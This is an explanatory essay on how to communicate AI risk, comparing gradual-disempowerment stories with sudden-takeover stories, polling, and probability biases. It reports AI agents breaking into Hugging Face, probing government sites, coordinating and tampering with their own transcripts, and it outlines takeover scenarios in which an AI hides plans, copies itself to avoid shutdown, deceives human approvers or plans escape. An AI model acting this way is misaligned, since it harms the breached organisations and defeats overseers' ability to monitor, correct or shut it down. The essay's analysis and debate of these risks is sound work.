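*AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, the same year as the paper on gradual disempowerment, and became much better known. US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and the book became a New York Times bestseller. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics, told CBS News that many people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centres. He thinks the mainstream hasn't yet taken in that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do".

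Some critics didn't accept the fast plots. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, objected that its case relies on an explosive gain in AI ability that the book hardly defends. Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that the argument doesn't need such a jump. Much of the criticism of *AI 2027* concerned its dates. The blogger titotal examined the model behind the forecast and argued that there was little justification for the shape of its curve. Critics can't challenge a gradual story this way if it has no dates, but its authors can't point to a successful prediction either.

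### What voters say about control

A campaigner who talks to voters about a candidate with an AI safety agenda was surprised that they readily accept phrases such as "we could lose control over it". The campaigner had expected them to say that AI only predicts words or that the industry is a bubble.

Others doubted that the voters meant the same thing. Companies, governments and employers already use AI in ways that ordinary people can't influence, and the voters may have had that in mind. One critic compared the campaigner to a UFO enthusiast who hears astronomers complain about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships. The campaigner replied that it matters more for allies to want the same policy than to share the same beliefs, and that astronomers and UFO enthusiasts both want better telescopes. That may be good politics, but it means we can't tell much from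 a friendly conversation about what the voter now believes. The campaigner also had no comparison group and wasn't asking about extinction.

People can also hold a slow and a fast picture of AI risk at once. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brings up *Terminator*, the film in which robots come back to kill everyone, and says he can't control what happens.

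A poll by Blue Rose Research comes closer to the subject of the gradual stories. The firm asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as success. In November 2026, the science writer Ruxandra Teslo published the main results in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026). Sixty-five percent of respondents rejected a world without work, and only 20 percent welcomed it. Some 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 58 percent would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Teslo interprets the results to mean that most people instinctively sense a slow loss of control in these futures, even if they have never heard of gradual disempowerment.

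The figures fit her interpretation but don't establish it. Someone may reject a world without work because they like their job or don't trust the government to pay them an income. The questions also describe where society might end up rather than how it gets there. And people can dislike a future without thinking it likely.

Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti's main conclusion in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* was that people want the gains shared broadly and equally, which is a demand about who owns the machines. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacked another of the firm's AI surveys as Democratic Party messaging because the survey's last slide was about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". This criticism is a reason to check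 the exact questions behind the November figures before relying on them, though it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

### Polls before and after the 2026 break-ins

Any change in public opinion in 2026 could be due to the news rather than to a story. In July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Some current and former Anthropic employees were also warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown.

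Several polls came before and after these events. The earlier ones are Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* and a March poll by Quinnipiac University, which Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) covers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a poll that Politico commissioned in September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of that month. The Los Angeles Times article covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers another October poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

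| Source | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February to 2 March | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| Newsmax | 19–23 March | AI's effect on daily life | 55% expect more harm than good |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | A potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
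| Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% say too fast |
| The Pulse of NH | October | Risks from the growth of AI | 62% see a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI, 33% of extinction |

The 52 percent in March and the 73 percent in September don't show a rise, because the first question was about AI taking control, the second was about human survival, and the pollsters were different. Wording alone can change the results a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 37 percent did so, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Negative views outweighed positive ones in all five surveys, so the general mood is clearly negative,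 though its exact level is uncertain.

Opinion was also worsening before the break-ins. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, while trust in AI-generated information hardly changed. In spring 2026, a Chapman University survey of Americans' fears ranked AI harming politics third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes these as worries about AI's effects on whole systems, which is close to the subject of the gradual stories. But the survey came months before CBS told its version.

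A national poll would probably miss the effect of even a very successful story. If 2 percent of American adults, about five million people, read one and a tenth of them changed their minds, the national figure would move by 0.2 percentage points. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the margin on a difference between two such polls is nearly 5. The number of readers doesn't show how many were persuaded either, because many of them may have been worried already.

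In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, nearly twice as many Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions as saw a high risk of extinction. This is the most interesting poll comparison for people who tell gradual stories, because extinction sounds more sudden. But extinction is also a far worse outcome, and respondents may have thought it less likely for that reason alone. Some may also have been thinking of people letting chatbots make everyday choices for them, rather than of a government whose orders no longer have any effect.

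## Why might a gradual story be easier to believe?

People who prefer gradual stories say audiences should find them believable because the stories need fewer disputed technologies, start from faults that people already see, explain why nobody switches the AI off, and don't need a malicious machine. No experiments seem to have tested these claims separately. The support comes mainly from people describing their own reactions, and the main argument against the claims draws on experiments about how people judge probability.

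### Fewer disputed technologies

Many sudden-takeover stories give the AI a technology that doesn't exist. In the Nintil post *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), the blogger José Luis Ricón quotes an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, get into people's blood and all strike at a set time.

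In 2013, a LessWrong user called leplen, who had some background in materials science, objected to the nanotechnology in this kind of scenario in *For FAI* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI). In leplen's view, arranging atoms at will may be beyond any intelligence, like building a chosen Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Such nanotechnology seemed to leplen less likely than superhuman AI, so including it made the whole scenario less likely. The nanotechnology also made leplen nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. A commenter agreed that the detail was unnecessary and called it "needlessly science-fictional".

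A newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, described a stronger reaction in 2022. They first came across the intelligence explosion and the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process. They decided the subject was stupid and stopped reading. They reconsidered after finding Ricón's essay, which leaves out nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion. Ricón's AI relies instead on speed, memory and planning, and most people already know that computers are fast, store a lot and win at chess.

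Specialists also disagree about self-improvement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that standard accounts of AI catastrophe often involve it, but argues that it is substantially less likely than people assume. A gradual story can work without it, because the supermarket only needs a system that buys better than its human buyers.

But neither leplen nor Ricón recommended a gradual story. In leplen's alternative, an AI takes control by manipulating people, rigging elections and killing its enemies. Ricón gives his AI the explicit goal of making Earth uninhabitable. Their complaints support removing exotic technology from the story, which a communicator can do while keeping the takeover sudden. Both also wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some of what put readers off then may sound less strange now.

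Gradual stories also rest on disputed assumptions, but about society rather than physics. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI doing nearly all paid work as well as people can, governments failing to respond effectively, and the loss of influence being permanent. An economist might find these assumptions as hard to accept as leplen found nanotechnology.

### Familiar faults and growing dependence

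A gradual story can begin with things listeners already know from experience, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers or a company that cuts staff to save money, so they don't have to take the first few steps on trust. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares even influence-seeking AI to familiar examples such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

Familiarity helps much less with the ending. People have lived with lobbyists and corrupt officials for centuries without losing control of civilisation, so a listener may expect the new problems to stay as manageable as the old ones. The storyteller has to explain what is different this time, so a gradual story still includes the claim that is hardest to believe, but later on. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the difference is that the economy and the state no longer need people, which nobody has ever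 experienced.

The third claim is about why people don't switch the AI off, an obvious question about any AI catastrophe. In a sudden-takeover story, the AI has foreseen that they would try and has hidden its plans or copied itself elsewhere, so the listener has to believe that it can outwit everyone responsible for it.

A gradual story doesn't require the AI to outwit anyone. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draw up its staff rota. In the first month, the clerk who used to do it could take over again by the afternoon. Ten years later, the clerk has retired, the rota has become far more complicated, and nobody could staff the wards tomorrow without the system. The hospital never decided to make the system irreplaceable. If the same thing happens in banks, power companies and ministries, switching off AI would disrupt essential services, much as switching off the internet would.

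This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it shows only that switching off would be expensive. The hospital could train new clerks and phase the system out over several years. For the story to end badly, people must also fail to agree to do this, because they don't see the danger or because they fear their rivals. Someone who trusts governments to deal with problems in time may find that failure no easier to believe in than a clever machine.

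### Malice and the Terminator

The robots in CBS's hammer factory don't plan to harm anyone, and neither does any AI in the account by Kulveit and colleagues. Both stories therefore avoid the idea of AIs plotting against people, which listeners might find silly, though Karnofsky's AIs and some of Christiano's do plot.

Sudden-takeover stories don't need hatred either. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that his side of the debate expects an AI to remove people because they could interfere with its goals, not because it spontaneously develops a wish to hurt them. The difference is that some gradual stories involve no plan against humans, whatever the motive.

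Many communicators want to leave it out because it reminds people of *The Terminator*, in which a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. The journalist Dylan Matthews retold Christiano's story for Vox under a headline stating that AI disaster "won't look like the Terminator". The blogger skluug pointed out in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) that the retelling had changed the second part. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano had meant power in general and later gave control of the military as a central example. This change made the Vox version less like the film than the original.

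In the post, skluug wanted communicators to stop denying that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*. Both the film and the worry about AI depend on the ideas that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them. If a speaker says that AI risk is nothing like the film and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners may think they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something.

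The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, provided that the analogy is to Skynet and not the android. He quotes the second film's explanation of Skynet's origins, in which computers replace the crews of stealth bombers and fly with a perfect record, so the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. When the system becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, but by then it can launch missiles. Hollywood's best-known sudden takeover therefore begins with a gradual handover, although the film describes it in only a few lines.

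Yglesias also likes the comparison because it distinguishes the danger from other worries about AI, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Gradual stories do this poorly. A listener who hears about Hammer Co. could easily conclude that the problem is unemployment.

After readers responded, skluug conceded in *followup on terminator* that many busy engineers and policy officials will ignore an idea that seems to come from a film, and that robot soldiers give the wrong impression of where the danger lies. But Aryeh Englander, who had explained AI risk to many people, wrote that they easily set aside the time travel and that the comparison with *The Terminator* made the risk feel real. Starting from present-day problems, as gradual stories do, had also worked for him, so his experience doesn't favour one approach over the other.

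The disagreement is partly about what a communicator should aim for. The journalist Kelsey Piper rejects the Terminator comparison and suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better one. Most people would accept that a company might sell something harmful for profit, but skluug thought the Philip Morris comparison gave no sense of an existential threat, and that one shocked listener may be worth more than ten who find the argument reasonable. If so, the most believable story might not be the most useful one. Another reader proposed testing the messages on real audiences, which would do more to settle the question than further anecdotes.

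### Why a detailed story can feel too likely

The main rejoinder to all four claims is that a story can become easier to believe without becoming more likely to be true. Suppose a gradual story has six steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most office work.
2. Companies use it to replace most of their staff.
3. Governments do the same.
4. Attempts to slow the process fail.
5. People lose the skills and money they would need to reverse it.
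6. The systems run society in ways that people can't change.

If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

A listener who finds each step plausible may conclude that the ending is about as likely as any one step, and so judge it three times as likely as they should.

A gradual story can have more steps than a sudden-takeover story and still be more likely. A sudden-takeover story with two steps, each with a 40 percent chance, has a 16 percent chance overall, and a longer story can exceed that if each step is likely enough. But listeners can't tell whether the gradual story is more likely from how convincing it feels.

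Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people can badly misjudge the probability of such combinations. In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect.

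It also appears in forecasts. In 1982, the two psychologists asked 245 students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2 percent. The others estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent. A group of 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, made the same error. On average, those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it a 0.14 percent chance, while those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break gave 0.47 percent.

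A causal link seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, 58 percent of respondents thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29 percent made the mistake. Motives have a similar effect. People ranked a suspect as more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to have killed an employee at all. Gradual stories consist largely of causes and motives. The owner of Hammer Co., for example, buys robots because a competitor has bought them. Each such reason makes the story more coherent but adds another condition that has to hold.

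*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that futurists can make a prediction seem more likely by adding detail, even though added detail makes it less likely. Leplen suspected that writers about AI mentioned nanotechnology for this reason, but that detail made the story less believable. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this error far less often when the parts of a description clash. Nanotechnology clashed with what a materials scientist knew, whereas the details of a gradual story fit most people's experience of work and business. Gradual stories may therefore be especially likely to make people believe more than the evidence supports.

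Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference.

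These were familiar events in the near future, and the effect didn't appear on every measure, so it may not apply to the loss of human control decades from now. If it does, being easy to imagine could also make the sudden-takeover story more believable, because most people have already seen such takeovers in films.

### Many paths to the same ending

A story can raise someone's estimate for a good reason. An analyst who had never considered how relations with the Soviet Union might break down learned something from the mention of Poland. The group that heard only about the break in relations may have been wrong to estimate so low. Similarly, a person who thinks humans could never lose control may not have thought of a way for it to happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but warn against using them as the main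 way to judge how probable it is. This defence doesn't apply to the people who compared the two heart-attack statements side by side.

Defenders can also point out that catastrophe doesn't depend on any one story. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) answered critics who thought the case for AI risk required a long chain of events. He argued that many different paths could each lead to catastrophe, and that people would have to block them all. One of his scenarios is a gradual handover of control as AI takes up a growing part of the economy. He notes that an AI that had slowly acquired great power might then find a way to increase it suddenly, so gradual and fast scenarios can combine.

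Suppose there are three gradual paths, each with the 26 percent chance from the example above. If they are independent of each other, the chance that at least one happens is

$$1-(1-0.26)^3 \approx 0.6$$

The ending is then more likely than not, even though each story is unlikely. But gradual paths are rarely independent. If the three share their first step, the chance falls slightly, to about 56 percent. If they share every step but the last, it falls to 33 percent. Critch's three versions all depend on competition, so an agreement that reduced competition would make all three less likely. Adding more versions of the same story therefore raises the probability much less than it may seem to.

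According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from one series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. After hearing a gradual story, a listener may overestimate the chance of those particular events and underestimate the chance that humans lose control in some other way.

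The argument from many paths doesn't favour gradual stories over sudden ones either. One reader of *For FAI* used this argument to defend Yudkowsky, saying that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so at least one was likely to work.

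## What are the objections to using gradual stories?

A gradual story can be believable and still be a bad one to tell. Listeners may accept it but feel no urgency, or see nothing in it worse than ordinary politics. They may ask for laws that don't address the danger, or misunderstand what the speaker fears.

### Why act this year?

If people lose control over twenty years without any decisive moment, a listener can always reason that one more year won't matter. In the supermarket story, that would seem true every year. A sudden-takeover story has a more obvious deadline, because people must act before someone builds the dangerous AI.

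In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) contrasts the quick reaction to COVID-19 with the slow reaction to climate change. He suspects that the risk from AI may resemble climate change in being "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". He uses the comparison to question whether society would make good use of a pause in AI development, but it applies just as well to people who have heard a gradual story. However, COVID-19 was also killing people in the listener's own town within weeks, so the comparison doesn't show that slowness caused the weak response to climate change.

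One reply is that a gradual loss of control could still happen soon. In Critch's story, most firms in the production web replace their staff within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economies and states have previously changed radically in a matter of years, when governments seized property or revoked rights. A speaker who expects people to lose control within ten years can say so.

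A better reply is that the lack of warning is a reason to act early. Waiting makes sense if a clear warning will come in time and delay does little harm. Neither condition holds for the hospital that lets AI draw up its staff rota. Suppose that going back to human clerks would cost £100,000 in the first year, and that this cost grows by half every year. After ten years it would be about £5.8 million, and the hospital would have had no warning that the time to switch back was running out.

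This reply has a weakness. "There will be no alarm" could justify acting now against any imaginable danger, so the speaker needs to offer something that listeners could observe. Boudreaux's measures, such as how often officials override an AI's recommendation, would help, and Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to estimate the degree of disempowerment. A parliament could decide in advance that a ministry must review its use of AI if officials override fewer than one recommendation in a hundred. A low figure might only mean that the advice is good, but the rule would at least settle when a review is due.

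Speakers can also use the idea of an intelligence explosion to set a deadline. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms to slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. This is a good reason to hurry, but it depends on AI abilities rising very fast, so a speaker who uses it should make clear that only the handover of control is slow.

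### Harm that looks like politics, or like prosperity

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano concedes that while people are still getting richer, there will be legitimate debate about whether the AI systems' aims are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

A listener may therefore treat the story as part of a political argument they already know. Someone who distrusts big companies will hear a case for breaking them up, and someone who distrusts the state will hear a case against surveillance. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. That expert could accept every step of the Hammer Co. story and still conclude that ordinary company regulation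 would be enough.

Some people fear a version of this problem in which AI makes human labour worthless and leaves most of the population in a permanent underclass. Barak doesn't think this could last in a democracy, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond.

The best reply is that people can usually reverse ordinary political harms. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done terrible things, including genocide. But those societies still relied on people, which left people some influence and meant that systems that didn't meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that limit. The speaker therefore has to explain that the harm is losing the ability to change course, which can happen while incomes rise. A rich woman might have a guardian who pays her bills and keeps her house warm, but if she can never dismiss him, she is comfortable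 only for as long as he chooses to look after her.

Some listeners would accept that arrangement, but the Blue Rose poll suggests that others wouldn't. Barak rejects a future controlled by AI or by a small unelected group "even if we are materially well off". The disagreement is about what makes a life go well, so adding more events to the story won't resolve it.

If listeners misunderstand the harm, they may also relax too soon. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) warns against telling people that AI is dangerous while stressing only the risks that are easy to understand. People who miss the main difficulties may later decide that the danger was smaller than they thought and want to go "full speed ahead". For example, listeners who think Hammer Co. is a story about lost jobs may believe that a government has solved the problem once it pays everyone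 a good income, even though they would then depend on that government.

### What listeners would ask for

Someone who has heard a gradual story might ask for limits on which decisions institutions can delegate to AI. They might also want laws that protect people's economic and political power, for example by reserving some public offices for humans or giving citizens a share of AI profits. Someone who has heard a sudden-takeover story would be more likely to ask for a halt, or for proof of safety before training begins. A test before release could come too late, since Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, plans its escape while still working inside the company.

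Kulveit and colleagues agree that the gradual risk needs "substantially different" research and policy. Making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough, because the robots at Hammer Co. already do what their owners want. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A speaker who convinces an audience must then admit that the available remedies might only slow the process.

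The table compares how much some common demands would help against each danger.

| Demand | Gradual loss of control | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of critical decisions | Keeps people involved, if they have the time and skill to disagree | Helps little if the AI can deceive the people who approve |
| Citizens' share of AI profits | Protects incomes, and some influence if governments can't withdraw it | No direct help |
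| Proof of safety before training | Helps little if each system works as its owner wants | Could prevent it, if the proof is reliable |
| Halt to training more powerful AI | Existing systems can still replace people | Could prevent it, if every developer complies |
| Limits on how fast abilities grow | Gives institutions more time to adapt | Gives researchers more time to solve safety problems |

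Some remedies for one danger, sudden or gradual, could make the other worse. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, propose policies for a period in which AI progress outpaces normal government. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's abilities can increase in a given time. They also recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policymaking so that governments can respond faster. To someone who has just heard a gradual story, this last proposal sounds like the danger the story describes. Chan and colleagues do recommend safeguards, such as giving citizens AI tools to detect others' unlawful uses of AI. But people worried about a sudden takeover and people worried about a gradual one could still reasonably vote differently on the same bill.

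Barak describes a similar conflict between control and distribution. If people fear that criminals will misuse AI or that it will escape, they may want to restrict the best models to governments and trusted companies. If they fear that a few people will gain too much power, they may want to give many more people access. Demands for a "pause" can also mean halting the training of bigger models, all AI research, or wider use of existing models. Barak notes that if companies stopped developing new models but kept selling current ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. That could speed up the handover in the supermarket story.

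A story can also lead people to demand the opposite of what the speaker wants. Karnofsky imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could be both powerful and dangerous. The friend takes in only the first part and rushes to help the right country build it first. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, though he doesn't give examples, and he worries most about national security officials. He calls the friend's view the "competition" frame and contrasts it with the "caution" frame, in which a race could leave everyone worse off.

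Gradual stories can easily encourage the competition frame. Hammer Co. gets into trouble because a competitor buys the robots first, and in Christiano's story, countries that slow down fall behind. A defence official might conclude that the army should automate sooner. Karnofsky prefers a message about conflict between misaligned AI and all humans, because it gives people a reason not to rush to build AI themselves. A sudden-takeover story conveys this easily, but in a gradual story the speaker has to show that the winners lose control too. In Critch's story, for example, the loss of oxygen threatens even the owners of the most successful firms.

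The best reply to the objection about remedies is that some measures help against both dangers. Reporting rules would let governments see how quickly companies are automating their research, and slower progress would give safety researchers and ministries more time. Barak thinks better technical safety would help in most of his scenarios, including those about abuse of government power, because oversight bodies need AI they can trust. A speaker campaigning for one of these measures can use either story.

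That reply doesn't help a speaker who mainly wants to halt the training of more powerful AI. Someone worried about Hammer Co. could support the halt and still see companies replace people with the systems they already have. Or they might decide that the halt is irrelevant and campaign for a tax on robots. The objection about remedies is therefore the most serious so far, because a more persuasive story would only produce more support for the wrong law.

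### Does the speaker believe it?

Speakers mislead people about their own views if they mainly fear a sudden takeover but tell a gradual story because audiences like it better. One reply is that many speakers do expect the gradual version. Researchers' statements about likelihood partly support this, but their views differ widely and some have changed.

In August 2020, 75 researchers from AI safety and governance answered a survey about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Assuming that such a catastrophe had happened, they divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were a sudden takeover of the kind Bostrom described, each half of Christiano's story, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five and 20 percent for "other."

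Respondents disagreed strongly, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more. They also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some 69 percent said they had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since entering the field. So a speaker in 2020 could honestly have told either story, but few could have claimed that the field as a whole favoured theirs. These answers are now dated, since they predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

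In Field's later survey of 111 AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the survey doesn't rank scenarios by likelihood. Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted took part, so those already interested in AI safety may be overrepresented.

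These clusters affect which story to choose. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool has good reason to dismiss Sable, but could still take Hammer Co. seriously because its robots have no aims of their own. Starting from a listener's assumptions is honest if the speaker also thinks the argument is sound. At least one of Field's respondents held something like the gradual view. This person thought the top misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and rising inequality.

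Barak wrote in July 2026 that AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it goes badly, his best guess is a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single one is the cause. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and a terrorist group then uses AI in an attack. The US government restricts new models to AI companies and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. This is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, which builds slowly and ends suddenly, than to Hammer Co.

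Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. He still considers it less likely than he otherwise might, since current models tend to fail in ways related to their assigned task and don't secretly pursue a goal of their own. He infers that companies can have AI systems monitor each other without expecting them to collude. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the case for relying on such monitoring, because agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, as Chan and colleagues recount.

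By September 2026, some leading researchers were giving more attention to fast scenarios. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could soon automate most AI research, and that this might compress years of progress into months. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Whether automation would compress progress this much depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, better AI adds to the research workforce fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries, so progress accelerates.

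Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The evidence is preliminary, and a shortage of computing power or the months needed for a training run could prevent the acceleration. Chan and colleagues don't say how likely a sudden takeover is compared with a gradual loss of control. They also describe a gradual process within the fast one, in which people do less of the research and so lose the expertise to find and fix problems.

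Christiano's view has changed more visibly. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that rapid progress could lead to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and stresses that these are subjective beliefs. Together, these figures imply that the risk rises to about 6 percent in each of the second and third years.

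Christiano thinks the full automation of AI research could be anywhere from several months to several years away. Within six months of it, he writes, there could be more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That speed matters because he said in 2019 that the faster AI progresses, the more events will look like the sudden picture. A speaker can still use *What failure looks like* to explain how institutions might stop serving their purpose, but would misrepresent Christiano by presenting it as what he now expects to happen first.

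### When may a speaker choose the more persuasive story?

Teachers often choose examples because their students will understand them, and choosing a story for that reason isn't dishonest in itself. But helping an audience understand is a different aim from getting it to agree. Christiano's list of goals that are easy or hard to measure begins with this contrast: persuading him is easy to measure, while helping him work out what is true is hard. A campaign that tests two stories and keeps whichever changes more survey answers is pursuing the easily measured goal, much like the institutions in his story.

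Karnofsky wants listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, instead of repeating a few words about AI risk. Someone who had heard only the Hammer Co. story would struggle if a sceptic asked why voters couldn't tax the factory. By this standard, a speaker should prefer the story that leaves people better able to answer such questions, even if another story produces more agreement.

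Karnofsky also thought about how his words would affect people. He called an earlier series of posts "The Most Important Century" partly because a century-long timescale seemed less likely to excite the people he most feared would rush to build AI. He also discussed misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He explains these choices in a footnote, and neither required him to say anything he didn't believe.

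When Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he similarly told readers that he had softened his writing because of his new role. One commenter found this funny because it came just after front-page news about rogue AIs. Another found it useful context because readers could work out what he might otherwise have written.

Whether a speaker also needs to mention the other story depends on what the audience is deciding. Suppose an adviser thinks there is an 8 percent chance of a sudden takeover and a 2 percent chance of a gradual loss of control. If a parliamentary committee asks her whether courts should let AI decide cases, she can tell the gradual story alone, because it bears directly on that decision. But if the committee is dividing a budget between court oversight and tests of the most powerful AI systems, it needs to know how likely she thinks each outcome is. Telling only the gradual story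 would mislead the committee, even if every sentence were true, and the conjunction effect could make the error worse.

She could still open with the gradual story if it is easier to follow. She would then need to say that she thinks a sudden takeover is four times as likely, and explain what the money for testing would do about it. This might make her talk less persuasive, but the committee would have the information it needs to divide the budget.

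## What did the pilot experiment with a gradual loss-of-control story find?

In a 2025 pilot, people who read a gradual story reported larger increases in concern about AI and support for regulating it than people who read any of three other texts. Chance could easily have produced these differences. The story was also much longer than some of the other texts and the only one to tell a detailed story about the future, so even a real effect might have nothing to do with the loss of control being gradual.

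Noah Wilson, a former engineer, described the experiment in *Effective AI Outreach*. He had spent months trying to convince friends and family that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some replied that people always panic about new technology, and others that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. Wilson thinks only a mass movement can slow AI development enough to make it safe, and he wanted to know which arguments would help build one.

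### Four texts and two questions

Wilson wrote four short texts, based on material he had found useful in these conversations.

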